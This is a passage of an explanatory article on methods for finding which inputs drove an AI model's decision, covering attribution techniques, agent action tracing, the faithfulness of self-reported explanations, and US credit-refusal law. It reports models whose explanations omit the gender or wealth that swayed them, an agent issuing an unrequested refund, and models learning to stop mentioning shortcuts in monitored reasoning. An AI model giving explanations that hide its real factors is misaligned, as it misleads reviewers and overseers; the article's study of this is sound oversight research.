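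Interactions can still be hard to present. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations used to check SPEX marked individual words, while SPEX outputs combinations. Agreement between the two doesn't show that people can understand the combinations.

For most reviewers, whole sentences are better factors than words because they keep phrases like "never fails" together, and 32 to 256 runs may be enough. Sentences in different documents can still interact. If a policy contains "refuse anyone with code 7" and a record contains "code 7", ContextCite would probably list both, but someone would have to explain that neither leads to a refusal alone.

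### Using the model's internals

Anyone who can run the model's code can score the inputs without deleting any of them. Zhong and colleagues show how several internal methods can score named fields. They trained small language models to make decisions from ten fields using planted rules, so they knew which fields mattered.

The gradient method starts with the difference Δ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding, eₜ. Software takes the gradient of Δ for those numbers, combines the slopes into one size per token and adds up the sizes for each field:

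field score = Σ ‖∂Δ / ∂eₜ‖

This score is a size, which is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the field favoured a yes or a no. Adding up the token scores can also give longer fields higher totals.

Relevance patching, or RelP, from Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), builds on a slower technique called activation patching. In activation patching, an analyst might run the model on a file with a missed payment and on an otherwise identical file without one. The analyst then copies the activity of one internal component from the second run into the first and sees how much the refusal weakens. This tests the component's effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component.

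Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the difference in each component's activity by its gradient:

estimated effect = (activity in changed run − activity in original run) × gradient

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on gradients, which are often unreliable in deep networks. RelP keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the components layer by layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes RelP as leaving the forward pass unchanged and using different rules for the backward pass.

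One rule applies where the network multiplies two values. If the values are 3 and 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient credits 6 to each, or 12 in total. RelP halves the credit, so each gets 3 and the total matches the output. Other rules hold attention weights and certain scaling factors constant during the backward pass, so those steps behave like weighted sums.

Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with actual activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model had to identify who received an object. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This gap was especially large, but RelP also did better across the other models they tested. RelP is still an estimate, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it only to suggest which neurons might matter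 before testing them directly.

To score the fields of a form, an analyst applies the same backward pass to the input tokens and adds up the results for each field. One of Zhong and colleagues' models approved any used car and ignored everything else. For a used BMW, RelP scored the car's condition at 7.85, its price at 6.82 and its year at 4.80. Condition correctly ranked first, but a list of the top two fields would have included price, which was not part of the model's rule.

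A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", with only a few active at a time. Another language model usually describes each feature after looking at texts that activate it. An analyst can then add up the activity of all the features whose descriptions mention a field. For the BMW, strongly active features included one for references to the brand and another for car models. These features were active because the prompt described a BMW, whether or not the brand affected the decision.

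Circuit tracing links such features into a graph that runs from the input tokens to the answer. Each link has a weight showing whether one feature strengthens or weakens the next. To find which fields influenced the answer, the analyst looks for strong paths that begin at a field's tokens. The graphs can be so large that Zhong and colleagues had to cut theirs to about 200,000 tokens before another language model could read them.

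People have usually worked out what the features in these graphs do by looking at examples one by one. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this by grouping features that respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output, then having a language model write and score a description of each group. The groups make a graph easier to read, but someone still has to connect them to items in the file.

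In Zhong and colleagues' tests against the planted rules, gradients and RelP helped predict decisions, but sparse-autoencoder features and circuit traces did not reliably help.

| Method | Typical cost for one answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence at a time | 99 runs for 98 sentences | Answer probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs | Answer probabilities |
| SPEX | About 20,000 runs for 100 inputs | A numerical output |
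| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs | A numerical output |
| Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Model internals |
| RelP with a changed prompt | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Model internals |

### Filtered Decision Logs

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, before it answers. For an agent, the natural factors are the tool results. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proposes Filtered Decision Logs, which show users a short rationale and a ranked list of the tool results behind a recommendation.

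The system works from a record of the agent's run. It converts each tool result, each reasoning step linked to it and the final answer into embeddings, which here represent the meaning of a whole text. Two texts about the same thing usually have a cosine similarity close to 1. Each tool result gets four signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer similarity | Similarity between the tool result and the answer | 0.40 |
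| Average relevancy | Mean similarity to the reasoning steps above the result in the record | 0.30 |
| Persistence | Share of those steps with a similarity above 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Structural proximity | 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of those steps | 0.10 |

Each tool result's score is a weighted sum of four values. The system sorts the tool results by score, keeps the K highest and labels each one high (0.70 or more), medium (0.40 to 0.70) or low (below 0.40). A user can exclude a source and run the agent again.

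If a tool result has no reasoning steps above it, the second and third signals are zero, and the system changes the weights for similarity to the answer and proximity to 0.80 and 0.20. In a career-advice example, a student's social media profile had no reasoning steps above it and a similarity of 0.68, so it scored 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.74, the highest of five sources. All results without reasoning steps above them get the same 0.20 for proximity, so they rank against each other by similarity alone.

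The scores therefore measure similarity, not causal influence. Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they sometimes interpret the rankings more strongly. In an investment example, company accounts scored 0.70, economic indicators 0.68, share-price data 0.67 and news 0.66. They conclude that the company's fundamentals and the wider economy drove the recommendation, not news hype, but a 0.04 gap in similarity can't show that.

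To test the rankings, they also removed tools and reran the agent, once in each of three scenarios. The new answers had similarities to the originals of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.75 without the top-ranked tool, and 0.91, 0.93 and 0.89 without the bottom-ranked tool. In the career example, excluding the social media profile changed the recommendation from policy analyst to data scientist, which is good evidence that this source mattered. The similarity figures are weaker evidence, because a source that resembles the answer has probably supplied much of its wording, so removing it will change the text even if the decision stays the same.

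The input most similar to a model's output may not be the one that influenced it most, as in this invented case. A bank's agent refuses anyone who appears on a fraud register. It writes, "We cannot offer Ms Reyes this loan. She has been a nurse for nine years, rents a flat and wants to buy a car." None of the three tool results has reasoning steps above it.

| Tool result | Similarity to answer | Log score | Decision without it | Similarity of new answer to original |
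|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | 0.85 | 0.88 | Refuse | 0.60 |
| Employer check | 0.50 | 0.60 | Refuse | 0.80 |
| Fraud register: "match: 1" | 0.10 | 0.28 | Approve | 0.90 |

The register decided the case but is ranked last, so a list of the top two factors would omit it. The ranking would still pass the tool-removal check, because the check compares texts. Without the profile, the agent still refuses but leaves out the personal details, so the text changes a lot. Without the register, the text is almost the same, but "cannot" becomes "can", which reverses the decision. Comparing the decisions would reveal the error.

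The user evaluation asked people a single question, whether the ranked evidence had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. Of the 50 people, 46 gave the evidence a thumbs up (all 25 professionals and 21 of the 25 students). The four students who disliked it had trouble understanding the signals. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether anyone noticed a wrong recommendation. The prototype used an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and made-up tool data.

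### Tracing an agent's action

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) tries to measure what led an agent to act. It notes that existing agent benchmarks mostly assess outcomes or safety, not which parts of a run caused those results.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a customer-service agent that issues a refund when a customer has only asked about a late parcel. Their method reveals the agent's history one step at a time and records how much each step raises the log-probability of the action:

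gain of step i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the probability of the refund is 2% after the customer's message and 60% after the agent retrieves a memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings. The memory's gain is log(0.60/0.02), or 3.4, so it is the obvious step to examine. Within a high-scoring step, the method ranks sentences by how far the action's probability falls when each one is removed and how well each one supports the action on its own.

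Because the steps have a fixed order, the first mention of a fact gets the credit and later repetitions may get none. The agent's own thoughts are also steps, so a thought like "I should issue a refund" could have a large gain without explaining why the agent thought so.

Qian and colleagues tested the sentence scores on eight agent runs they constructed. Five annotators chose the sentences they thought most likely to have caused the action. The top-scoring sentence was among those chosen by all five about 94% of the time, compared with 81% for ContextCite. The test therefore measures agreement with human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than faithfulness.

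*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes testing a step more directly by changing it, running the agent again from there and checking whether the outcome changes. It argues that blaming the step that issued a refund is a mistake when the agent had already decided on the refund one step earlier. Language models are poor at finding the faulty step from the transcript, with a best accuracy of about 14% on the benchmark the paper cites. Replay needs a safe copy of the tools so that tests don't issue real refunds.

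A reviewer may also have more than one question about the same action. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the policy may explain why it was allowed to, while the customer's message explains where it got the booking number. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. Their method has a small open model compare the agent's action with an alternative that leaves out the part the reviewer is asking about. The method then uses gradients to find the steps that most affect the comparison, and gives extra weight to steps whose wording relates to the question.

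This method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 64 forward passes for ContextCite in the same tests. With the small model Granite 3.3-2B, it ranked the correct source first for 57% of questions and in the top five for 87%. The figures for ContextCite were 38% and 59%, but it could not take the question into account. With Qwen3.5-2B, however, deleting one step at a time ranked the right step first more often than the new method did, by 45% to 38%.

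Combining three small models, with another language model to settle disagreements, raised the accuracy to 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general-purpose models asked directly, scored 60.4%. The method doesn't require access to the model that acted, which is useful when a company offers its model only as an online service. Without that access, though, the method can show where the record contains a basis for an action, but not that the agent relied on it. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction and say that the results should support human judgement, not replace it.

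## Asking a language model to name its own factors

The easiest way to get a top-factor list from a language model is to ask for one. Asking for the three facts that most influenced the answer adds one sentence to the prompt, whereas ContextCite requires 32 to 256 extra runs and RelP requires access to the model's internals. The reply, called a self-report, also uses terms a reviewer knows, such as "the applicant's payment history". But a language model produces a self-report the same way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words, so the report can be plausible without naming the factors that actually drove the answer.

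### Comparing explanations with measured effects

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the factors a model cites in its explanations with the factors that change its answers. They called these factors concepts and calculated two numbers for each concept in a question.

The causal concept effect (CE) measures how much the model's answers change when someone edits the concept and leaves the rest of the question alone. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the comparison is between two sets of probabilities. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) its probability after the edit, then

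CE = average over edits of Σ P′(y) · ln[ P′(y) / P(y) ]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. This quantity, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the edit changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which answer the concept favoured.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the fraction of the model's explanations, across both the original and edited questions, that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

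The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. A score near 1 means the explanations cite the influential concepts often and the others rarely. A negative score means they tend to cite the least influential concepts.

### Two applicants for a nursing job

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Matton and colleagues asked the model 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

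| | Original | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose candidate A, aged 54 | 26% (man) | 70% (woman) |
| Chose candidate B, aged 26 | 74% (woman) | 30% (man) |
| Explanations citing traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations citing age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations citing gender | 0% | 0% |

The model preferred the woman both times, and its explanations never mentioned gender. From these percentages, the causal effect of gender is

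0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

while its explanation-implied effect is 0.

The table also shows how little the cited factors achieved between them. Averaged over the two versions, the model chose candidate B's age, traits and skills over candidate A's 52% of the time, only 2 points from an even split. Being the woman moved a candidate's chances by 22 points in either direction. (Age and skills may each have had a larger effect and partly cancelled out.)

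Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself. One explanation for preferring candidate B in the original question was that the job involves problem-solving, which only her description mentioned. One given after the swap was that candidate A, at 54, probably had more life and work experience. A recruiter who saw just one of these would have no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Checking the cited factors against the application wouldn't help, because the ages and skills are correct. Even testing whether age and skills affected the decision wouldn't reveal the role of gender unless someone thought to test that too.

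### Bias questions and medical questions

To apply the method to many questions, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each one, write the edited versions, and record which concepts the explanations cited. They collected 50 responses to each version from three models. Fifty responses give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, so the researchers also used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts in other questions.

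The study used two sets of 30 questions. In one set, adapted from a test of social bias, the model had to choose between two people on deliberately weak evidence. The other set comes from medical licensing exams, and each question describes a patient. The table gives the average faithfulness scores, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
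| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model has the highest score in both columns, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. All three are more than two years old, so the figures are poor evidence about current systems. The individual cases are more useful because they show what an unfaithful self-report looks like.

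In one bias question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say which man is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that there was no way to tell, and the GPT models' explanations attributed this to the ambiguous evidence. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, though the evidence was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the caution that developers train into models for sensitive subjects, and the explanations omitted this. GPT-3.5 showed a less familiar kind of bias when the researchers swapped the men's wealth. It was more than twice as likely to pick the man who asked for help when he was the rich one.

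The case also shows how the score behaves:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had hardly any effect, and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect. The plain correlation between its two columns is −0.5, but the published score is −0.34 because pooling pulls each question's score towards the average for the whole set. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, its second-largest influence. They always mentioned its largest influence, and with three concepts, mentioning it is enough for a high correlation.

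A medical example is closer to the lists a hospital might show a doctor. The question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, her mental state on arrival ("alert and oriented") had the largest effect of any concept, with a CE of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A two-item list based on these explanations would contain two minor factors and omit the main one.

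The measured effects are also limited because Matton and colleagues edit one concept at a time. This can miss factors that stand in for each other, as one-at-a-time removal did with high card use and short credit history in the loan example. A model that truthfully cited both would score worse. They acknowledge that the method sometimes fails on correlated concepts and that GPT-4o made some mistakes in its edits. They also found that prompting the models to avoid stereotypes didn't make the explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less so.

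### Reporting preferences that nobody wrote down

Other experiments give a more favourable picture. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models new preferences at random and then asked the models to describe them. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character preferred whichever option had the higher total:

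score of an option = Σ ωᵢ · (value of attribute i)

They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to infer his preferences.

The researchers first used new choices to work out which weights the models had learned. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Then, in separate conversations, they asked each model to report how heavily it weighed each attribute. The models made no choices in these conversations, so they had none to consult. The table gives the correlation between reported and learned weights.

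| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before the models learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's reports captured about 29% of the variation in the weights before this training and 55% after it, as measured by the squared correlations. The training also improved the models' reports on preferences they already had, which suggests that they had learned something more general than answers about fictional characters.

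These reports are global explanations, however, and a top-factor list concerns one choice. Under the scoring rule, the contribution of attribute i to preferring condo a over condo b is

ωᵢ · (aᵢ − bᵢ)

If both condos have the same ceiling height, it doesn't affect the choice between them, even if it has the largest of the five weights. A model would have to combine its weights with the facts of the case to name the right factor, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test that step.

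### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They argue that many older tests no longer work. A common one plants a misleading hint in the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint when the model follows it, but capable models increasingly ignore such hints, which leaves fewer cases to test. They also object to editing one concept at a time, because such edits can produce medically inconsistent patient descriptions and can't show whether an explanation captures how concepts interact.

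Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
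4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The result is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean that predictors were always right with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made them less accurate.

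Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when averaged over five predictors, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no consistent difference among the leading commercial models.

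Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. For two models, the researchers estimated the highest NSG that this randomness would allow, which was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models actually scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall came from information that the explanations could have included but didn't.

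An explanation might help only because it gives a sensible account of the answer, one that any competent model could have written. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with an outsider's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
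| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than the outsiders' in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the outsider was the stronger model. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is small, since the outsiders' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of what a predictor gains from a self-report is therefore a reasonable guess about how such cases work.

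Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% left all five predictors with the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one example, which resembles the nursing case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question. This kind of omission therefore persists in models much newer than those Matton and colleagues tested.

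### Useful on average, silent on one factor

These findings can both be true, because an explanation can improve predictions overall while always leaving out the same factor. Suppose a bank's language model decides mostly on payment history, but an applicant's gender changes the outcome in some close cases. Its explanations describe the role of payment history well and never mention gender. A predictor reviews 100 pairs of similar applicants. Ten of the pairs differ only in gender, and the decision changes in six of those.

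| The two applicants differ in | Pairs | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial facts | 90 | 66 | 75 |
| Gender | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 79 |

The NSG is 9/30, or 30%, which would put this model among the better ones in the study. But the explanations omit gender, so the predictor treats it as irrelevant and gets all six changed decisions wrong. If the explanations disclosed gender's effect, the NSG could rise to 50%. The omission lowers the score, but an auditor who sees only "30%" can't tell whether the explanations left out gender or were just vague about finances. Mayne and colleagues say that NSG measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst one.

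How well a model names its factors probably also depends on the kind of factor. Plunkett and colleagues' results may not carry over to race or gender, because developers shape what models write about those subjects but not about factors like ceiling height. The evidence on this is mixed. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. But in predicting income, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from difficulty in describing how relevant factors counted, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

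A self-report is therefore a reasonable first draft of a top-factor list, particularly for ordinary factors that a reviewer can check in the file. But it is weak evidence that a factor didn't count, so an office still has to test a forbidden factor by changing it and running the case again. Because a language model's answers vary, one rerun is not enough. About 20 answers to each version would usually reveal a swing as large as the 44 points in the nursing example, but detecting a 5-point swing could take more than 1,000 answers to each.

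### Rewarding accurate disclosure

Since ordinary training doesn't check self-reports against behaviour, some researchers have added training that does. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert something into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. The insertion may be a single word, as when "Jordan stayed late at the office" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". Or it may be an opinion, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is C. Two yes/no values describe each case:

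- I (influence) is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not.
- M (mention) is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it does not.

The model earns a reward of 1 when M = I and 0 otherwise, so it gains by mentioning influential insertions and leaving out the rest. During training, it writes 16 explanations for each question, and the software makes those with higher rewards more likely. Half of the training cases have influential insertions, so mentioning every insertion or mentioning none would earn the reward only half the time.

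The researchers measure success by the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset, a score called Phi-CCT. For example, suppose insertions change the answer in 50 of 100 cases. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 insertions and 10 of the 50 that didn't change the answer, the score is 0.6. The table gives the scores for two small models before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
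|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.06 to 0.61 |
| Random words | Random words | 0.05 to 0.54 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Opinions | Opinions, new datasets | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.69 |
| Random words | Random words, new datasets | −0.07 to 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Opinions | Random words | 0.05 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.21 |
| Random words | Opinions | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

Before training, the explanations were almost unrelated to whether an opinion had swayed the answer. Afterwards, they disclosed the opinion's influence fairly reliably, and for Qwen this held on new datasets too. But the training hardly transferred from one type of insertion to the other. The largest change was Llama's rise from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words after training on opinions. (This direction comes from the paper's results table; its main text gives the reverse.) A lender that trained its model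 to disclose the influence of a customer's opinion could not assume that it would also disclose the influence of a postcode.

Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this on familiar kinds of question, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence. Evidently, detecting a factor when asked about it by name is a different ability from mentioning it unprompted, which a top-factor list requires.

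There are reasons to be cautious about the high scores. The researchers recorded which insertions were influential before training and didn't update the record as the models changed, so part of the gain may come from shifts in the models' answers. Software also counted a mention whenever the inserted word appeared in the explanation, whatever the explanation said about it. In one case, the word "tutorially" had changed Llama's answer to a question about what someone called Remy would do next. The trained model earned its reward for writing that Remy would give directions without worrying whether they were "organized in a tutorially fashion". A reader would not learn from this that the word had changed the answer. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, which gives a reviewer less information.

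### Training a copy to explain the original

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train a copy of the deciding model to explain the original, so the model being explained doesn't change during training. To test input factors, they give the original a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The copy has to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The correct response comes from running the original without the hint, so the training data need no human judgement.

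| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Both parts correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

The hint affected the answer in about half of the questions, but the untrained model reported an effect only 8.6% of the time. After training, the copy of Qwen was right more often than Llama by 25 points, although both learned from the same kind of examples. This lead is much larger than the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanation, perhaps because they tested models with no such training. The lead suggests that models hold usable information about themselves that they don't normally put into words.

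Li and colleagues found the same pattern when models described what happens inside a network. After training, Llama-3.1-8B described its own internal features better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. It reached 71% to 89% of its final performance with only 0.8% of the training examples.

To produce a top-factor list, the original model could decide the case and the trained copy could name the factors. But in the hint experiment, the question already names the suspected factor, and the copy only has to judge whether it mattered. An office could ask the copy about each field in a loan application and list the fields the copy says would change the decision if removed. That would still miss two factors when either one is enough to produce the decision, unless the office also asked about removing pairs. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings people must always check such reports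 against more rigorous tests.

### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make self-reports worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might penalise this reasoning, or a later explanation, for mentioning an unwanted shortcut.

A model can avoid a penalty that depends on its text either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Cheah and colleagues' reward instead compares the text with a measured change in the answer, so the model loses its reward if it leaves out an influential factor. Researchers have also trained models to give false reasons, to test methods that look for the real ones.

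Google tries to avoid this pressure with its Gemini models. According to its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal. Mowshowitz thinks such precautions have kept the reasoning informative so far, but that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from the rest of training.

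An office that adapts a model to its own work could create the same pressure without noticing. Suppose a bank's compliance team marks every self-report that mentions gender as an error, and the bank uses those marks to train the next version. The model might stop using gender, or it might only stop mentioning it, and the team couldn't tell which from the reports. It would be safer to penalize the model according to how much its decision changes when someone edits the applicant's gender, since it can't reduce that change by rewording its explanation.

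## Written reasons for refused credit and the laws that require them

Lenders have made top-factor lists for longer than anyone else. Since the 1970s, US law has required them to tell applicants why they were refused, and applicants usually can't see or question the model. Regulators therefore had to decide which factors a lender must name, and how much it must explain, long before anyone applied Shapley values to a prediction.

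### What Regulation B requires

Regulation B sets out the detailed rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under section 1002.9(b), a lender's statement of reasons must be specific and must give the principal reason or reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. It can send the reasons with that notice or tell her that she has a right to ask for them.

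The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, there is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender with only one real reason can give just that one.

The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. In the terms used earlier, the law requires the list to be faithful but doesn't require it to be plausible. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". If the age of an applicant's car was a reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Writing "insufficient income" instead would break the rule, even though it sounds more sensible.

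The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. A letter can therefore meet the standard without making clear what the lender objected to.

The commentary also covers decisions that a model and a person make together. If the applicant fails the model's scoring, the reasons must come from the factors in the model. If she passes and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored some of the same facts. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her after a further look, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review, and there should preferably still be no more than four in total. An officer who makes the final decision therefore can't just copy the model's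 list into the letter.

Applicants often get a second list, which is easy to confuse with the first. When a lender uses a credit score in its decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. Sending this list doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because the factors explain the score and the lender may have refused the applicant for something else.

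### Turning points into reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. More points are better, unlike in the loan rule from earlier sections, where points measured risk. Suppose a lender's scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 150.

| Factor | Maximum | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
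| Payment history | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Card use | 60 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Recent enquiries | 30 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Total | 260 | 180 | 152 | 110 |

The lender has to decide what to compare her points with before it can find her top reasons. The next table shows each of the other three columns minus her points, assuming the letter will give two reasons.

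| Factor | Below the maximum | Below all applicants | Below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Card use | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Recent enquiries | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Two reasons given | Length of history, card use | Card use, payment history | Card use, recent enquiries |

The CFPB says both comparisons with average applicants are acceptable, as is any other method that gives substantially similar results. It doesn't mention points lost against the maximum, and that method gives a very different result here, ranking length of history first when both comparisons rank it last.

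The maximum is a poor comparison for length of history because hardly anyone reaches it. The average applicant gets only 40 of the 90 points, so nearly everyone appears to lose many points there. If our applicant had 45 points for length of history, she would be above average on that factor, but her total of 125 would still be below the pass mark. Length of history would remain her top reason for refusal if measured against the maximum.

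The two accepted methods also give different second reasons. Comparing her with people who just passed seems more useful for a refusal, since it shows where she fell short of applicants who got the loan. Comparing her with everyone mixes in the strengths of applicants who passed easily. Either method is lawful, but a lender that switches between them could give two identical applicants different reasons.

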